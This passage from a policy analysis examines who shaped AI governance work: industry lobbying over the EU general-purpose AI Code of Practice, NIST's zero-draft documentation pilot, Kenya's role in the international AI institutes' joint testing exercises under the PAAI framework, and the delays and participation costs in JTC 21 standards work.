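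There are fair reasons to meet developers separately. They know which tests they can carry out, and a voluntary code achieves little if no developer signs it. But in a closed workshop, a company does not have to answer critics who would challenge it in a larger meeting. Concessions also don't guarantee that developers will sign, and Meta rejected the finished Code.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the drafting through interviews and lobbying papers. Euronews (2025) reported their conclusion that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. The European Writers' Council, which had taken part in the drafting, raised similar concerns in *EWC raises concerns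 of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

The complaints continued as the work neared its end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. The two campaign groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

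These complaints are good evidence of unequal access, since the Commission itself announced the separate workshops, but weaker evidence of unequal influence. A lobbying paper shows what Meta wanted, but showing that it had influence would require finding passages that changed afterwards and ruling out other reasons for the changes. The chairs wrote in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that feedback had led to "substantial changes", but this does not identify whose feedback it was. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation shaped the Code significantly, partly because legislators had added general-purpose AI to the Act late and left the rules for it rather vague.

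The clearest claim of a gain for the public came from Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who co-led its work on the AI Act. He said that he and others had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the Code's final text, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. This is his own account, and a legislator can put pressure on the Commission in ways that most of the 1,000 participants could not. The same article reports that industry groups still found the Code too restrictive, while civil society groups thought the drafters had deferred to companies. Both sides would have had reason to complain about almost any compromise, so their complaints don't show that the Code was balanced.

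### Comments before the committee starts

NIST has tried to involve people earlier. Its "zero drafts" are thorough proposals for a standard, which NIST writes with public input before any formal committee begins work. As NIST describes it, the procedure has five steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks people which ones matter most and what a standard on them should cover.
2. It publishes an outline for each topic it selects.
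3. It uses the comments on the outline to write a first draft.
4. It revises the draft after further comments.
5. It submits the result to a standards organisation, which can change it or decline to take it up.

People can comment on NIST's Zero Drafts pilot by email, without joining a standards body, paying a fee or travelling. An organisation can host a session where its members speak to NIST. According to Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, NIST also consults its own AI consortium and a working group on AI standards. The pilot began in March 2025 and covers two of the four topics NIST proposed: testing AI, and the documentation that developers publish about their models and datasets.

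The documentation project is the easiest of the four procedures to check, because NIST published an outline and a later draft, and the comments are public record. Two requests from opposite sides are useful to compare.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, asked for clearer guidance on documenting entire AI systems (CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*). A system includes the software around a model, such as the filters that block some of its answers. The request matters because a job applicant deals with the whole hiring system, and a fault may lie outside the model. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) acknowledged "substantial interest" in the subject but left it out because there was less research on such documentation. The first full draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*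 (July 2026), left it out again for much the same reason and asked how to widen the scope without having to cover everything.

The software industry group BSA (2025) asked for tiered documentation and better protection of proprietary information. The July draft has something like tiers, with a short basic template and a longer "default profile" that an organisation can modify or replace. The basic template for datasets has seven fields, of which one is required and two are recommended. In the template for models, the fields on training and evaluation are optional, so a developer could follow it without publishing any test results.

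BSA therefore seems to have got more of what it wanted than the Center for Democracy & Technology did. But BSA's comments may not have caused the change, because NIST's earlier outline had already discussed confidentiality, mentioned specialised profiles and asked which fields to require. A smaller change can be traced most clearly to commenters, who wanted concrete examples of how to fill in the templates. Amironesei and Dunietz responded by asking which kinds to add.

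Amironesei and Dunietz also point out that companies that ask their audiences for input can increase trust and accountability by explaining what input they received, whether they acted on it and why. NIST partly does this in its notes to reviewers, as with the decision on entire systems. It could also publish a list of the main requests with its answer to each.

Even if NIST accepts a requested change, the change might not last, because NIST will be only one of many participants once it hands the document to the American committee that takes part in SC 42. Comments on the draft closed on 16 September 2026, so nobody yet knows whether early input will survive the formal process. It would be worth checking whether the people who commented by email can still take part once the text reaches SC 42, where money and membership are again barriers.

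### Joint tests and the PAAI framework

In the fourth procedure, people helped to produce a test. The international network of government AI institutes published three joint testing exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues studied who did what in them, using a framework they call PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence:

- Power is control over the evaluation and over the resources it needs.
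- Access covers the terms on which evaluators can use those resources, and for how long.
- Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to inform.
- Independence is whether evaluators can do and continue their work without somebody else's approval.

The framework divides power in two. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and access to models. This gives four combinations:

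| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator controls the design | Constrained independence: free to work, but short of resources | Dependent innovation: able to design a test, but reliant on others to run it |
| Others control the design | Execution without design: runs other people's tests | Extractive collaboration: supplies data or labour for other people's work |

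Adan and colleagues first applied this to African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately, then discussed disagreements until they agreed. They classified four projects as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. Only SAfriSenti and a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda reached high independence.

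Money and hardware don't fully explain the difference. Sunbird used about 20 hours of computing on high-end processors, which a charitable grant paid for. A Barcelona team used only one ordinary graphics card to test an AI system that reads fetal ultrasound scans. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and the paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting the images, but the design and analysis took place in Spain. The African hospitals could probably have afforded the graphics card, but they had no documented part in deciding how it was used.

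African researchers led the design of IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, but they relied on five separate short-term sources of money, computing and model access. They would have to apply again to test the next generation of models.

### Kenya's ten tasks

Kenya is the network's only African member, and its role grew between the second and third exercises. In February 2025, Singapore ran two models in ten languages on its own platform. Kenyan staff labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In July 2025, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools those tasks needed. Among the institutes not leading the exercise, only one other contributed new tasks.

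This is the clearest change in the four procedures that can be traced to an added participant. But Singapore ran the tasks, wrote the scoring guides and led the analysis. There is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise, so Adan and colleagues still classify its part as extractive collaboration. That label seems harsh because Kenya's contribution changed the test and its staff were credited as co-authors, though the framework is designed to record credit separately from control.

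Control over scoring mattered because the July exercise used AI models to score the answers, and their scores differed from human reviewers' in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a poor result in Kiswahili could reflect a mistake by the scoring model. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice such mistakes but had not chosen the scoring system.

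The other members' roles show that national income does not determine who gets control. The institutes that led each exercise also ran its models. Canada is a rich country, but there is no record of it running any. The EU AI Office ran some tests in July but designed no new parts. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises but led neither.

These findings rest on published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Kenya may have run models without anyone reporting it, or may have agreed to write tasks rather than run models. The report on the first exercise names only its three leaders. Two of the three exercises are also among the twelve African projects, so the two parts of the study do not independently confirm each other. Adan and colleagues plan interviews, which could establish whether Kenya asked to run its tasks and, if so, what it was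 told.

They recommend giving each participating institute direct access to the models and letting it lead at least one part of the exercise, including the scoring. Under this approach, Kenya could have run and scored its own ten tasks. It would also need written permission to reuse the tasks later, because taking part in a single exercise would not leave it able to test new models.

The network has since moved on to writing shared guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul in July 2026 and that the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a follow-up paper. Canada's paper suggests that an institute can help shape guidance without having run the joint tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*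 recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This could prevent the trouble with Kiswahili if the sample includes enough Kiswahili. The advice may well have come from the joint exercises, but the guidance does not link it to any one institute.

### The price of more voices

Slow procedures delay protection for the people they are supposed to help. The Code of Practice took a little over nine months from its opening meeting to publication in July 2025. NIST took about 16 months from announcing its pilot to producing a first full draft. JTC 21's first AI Act standard reached the Official Journal almost three and a half years after the Commission's original request. The tasks were too different to compare their speed fairly, but job applicants are still waiting for the EU's rules on hiring software, which legislators postponed partly because the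 standards were late.

Wider participation is unlikely to have been the main cause of the delays in JTC 21's work, since civil society had few representatives there. A presentation to member states' officials, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), acknowledges that including different views takes time and that many of JTC 21's experts were new to writing standards. But Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, and large companies also contributed to the dispute over quality management that held up the work for more than a year.

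Attempts to save time can make participation harder. In late 2025, JTC 21 set strict time limits for dealing with comments. At the time, its working group on risk management was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. A company with several experts can divide up that work, while a union's only expert has to decide which requests to ignore. The group had also postponed contributions to a catalogue of risks until 2026 so that it could finish the main standard sooner. This was a reasonable way to meet a deadline, but companies may start using the standard before they have the catalogue.

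An organisation that spends months commenting on a draft without influencing it has less time for court cases, research or campaigning, and its presence may make the result look more representative than it is. Taking part can still be worthwhile because people learn from it. The European Writers' Council, for example, could criticise the Code's procedure from its own experience. ANEC's training could also be useful in later standards work, even if its experts change little in the current drafts.

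A standards committee may be the wrong place to seek influence over some decisions. At the January 2026 seminar, the ETUC cited work allocation and the management of employees' performance as areas where standardisation reaches its limits, because unions and employers negotiate them. A union can refuse to sign in those negotiations, whereas in JTC 21 it can only attach an unfavourable opinion.
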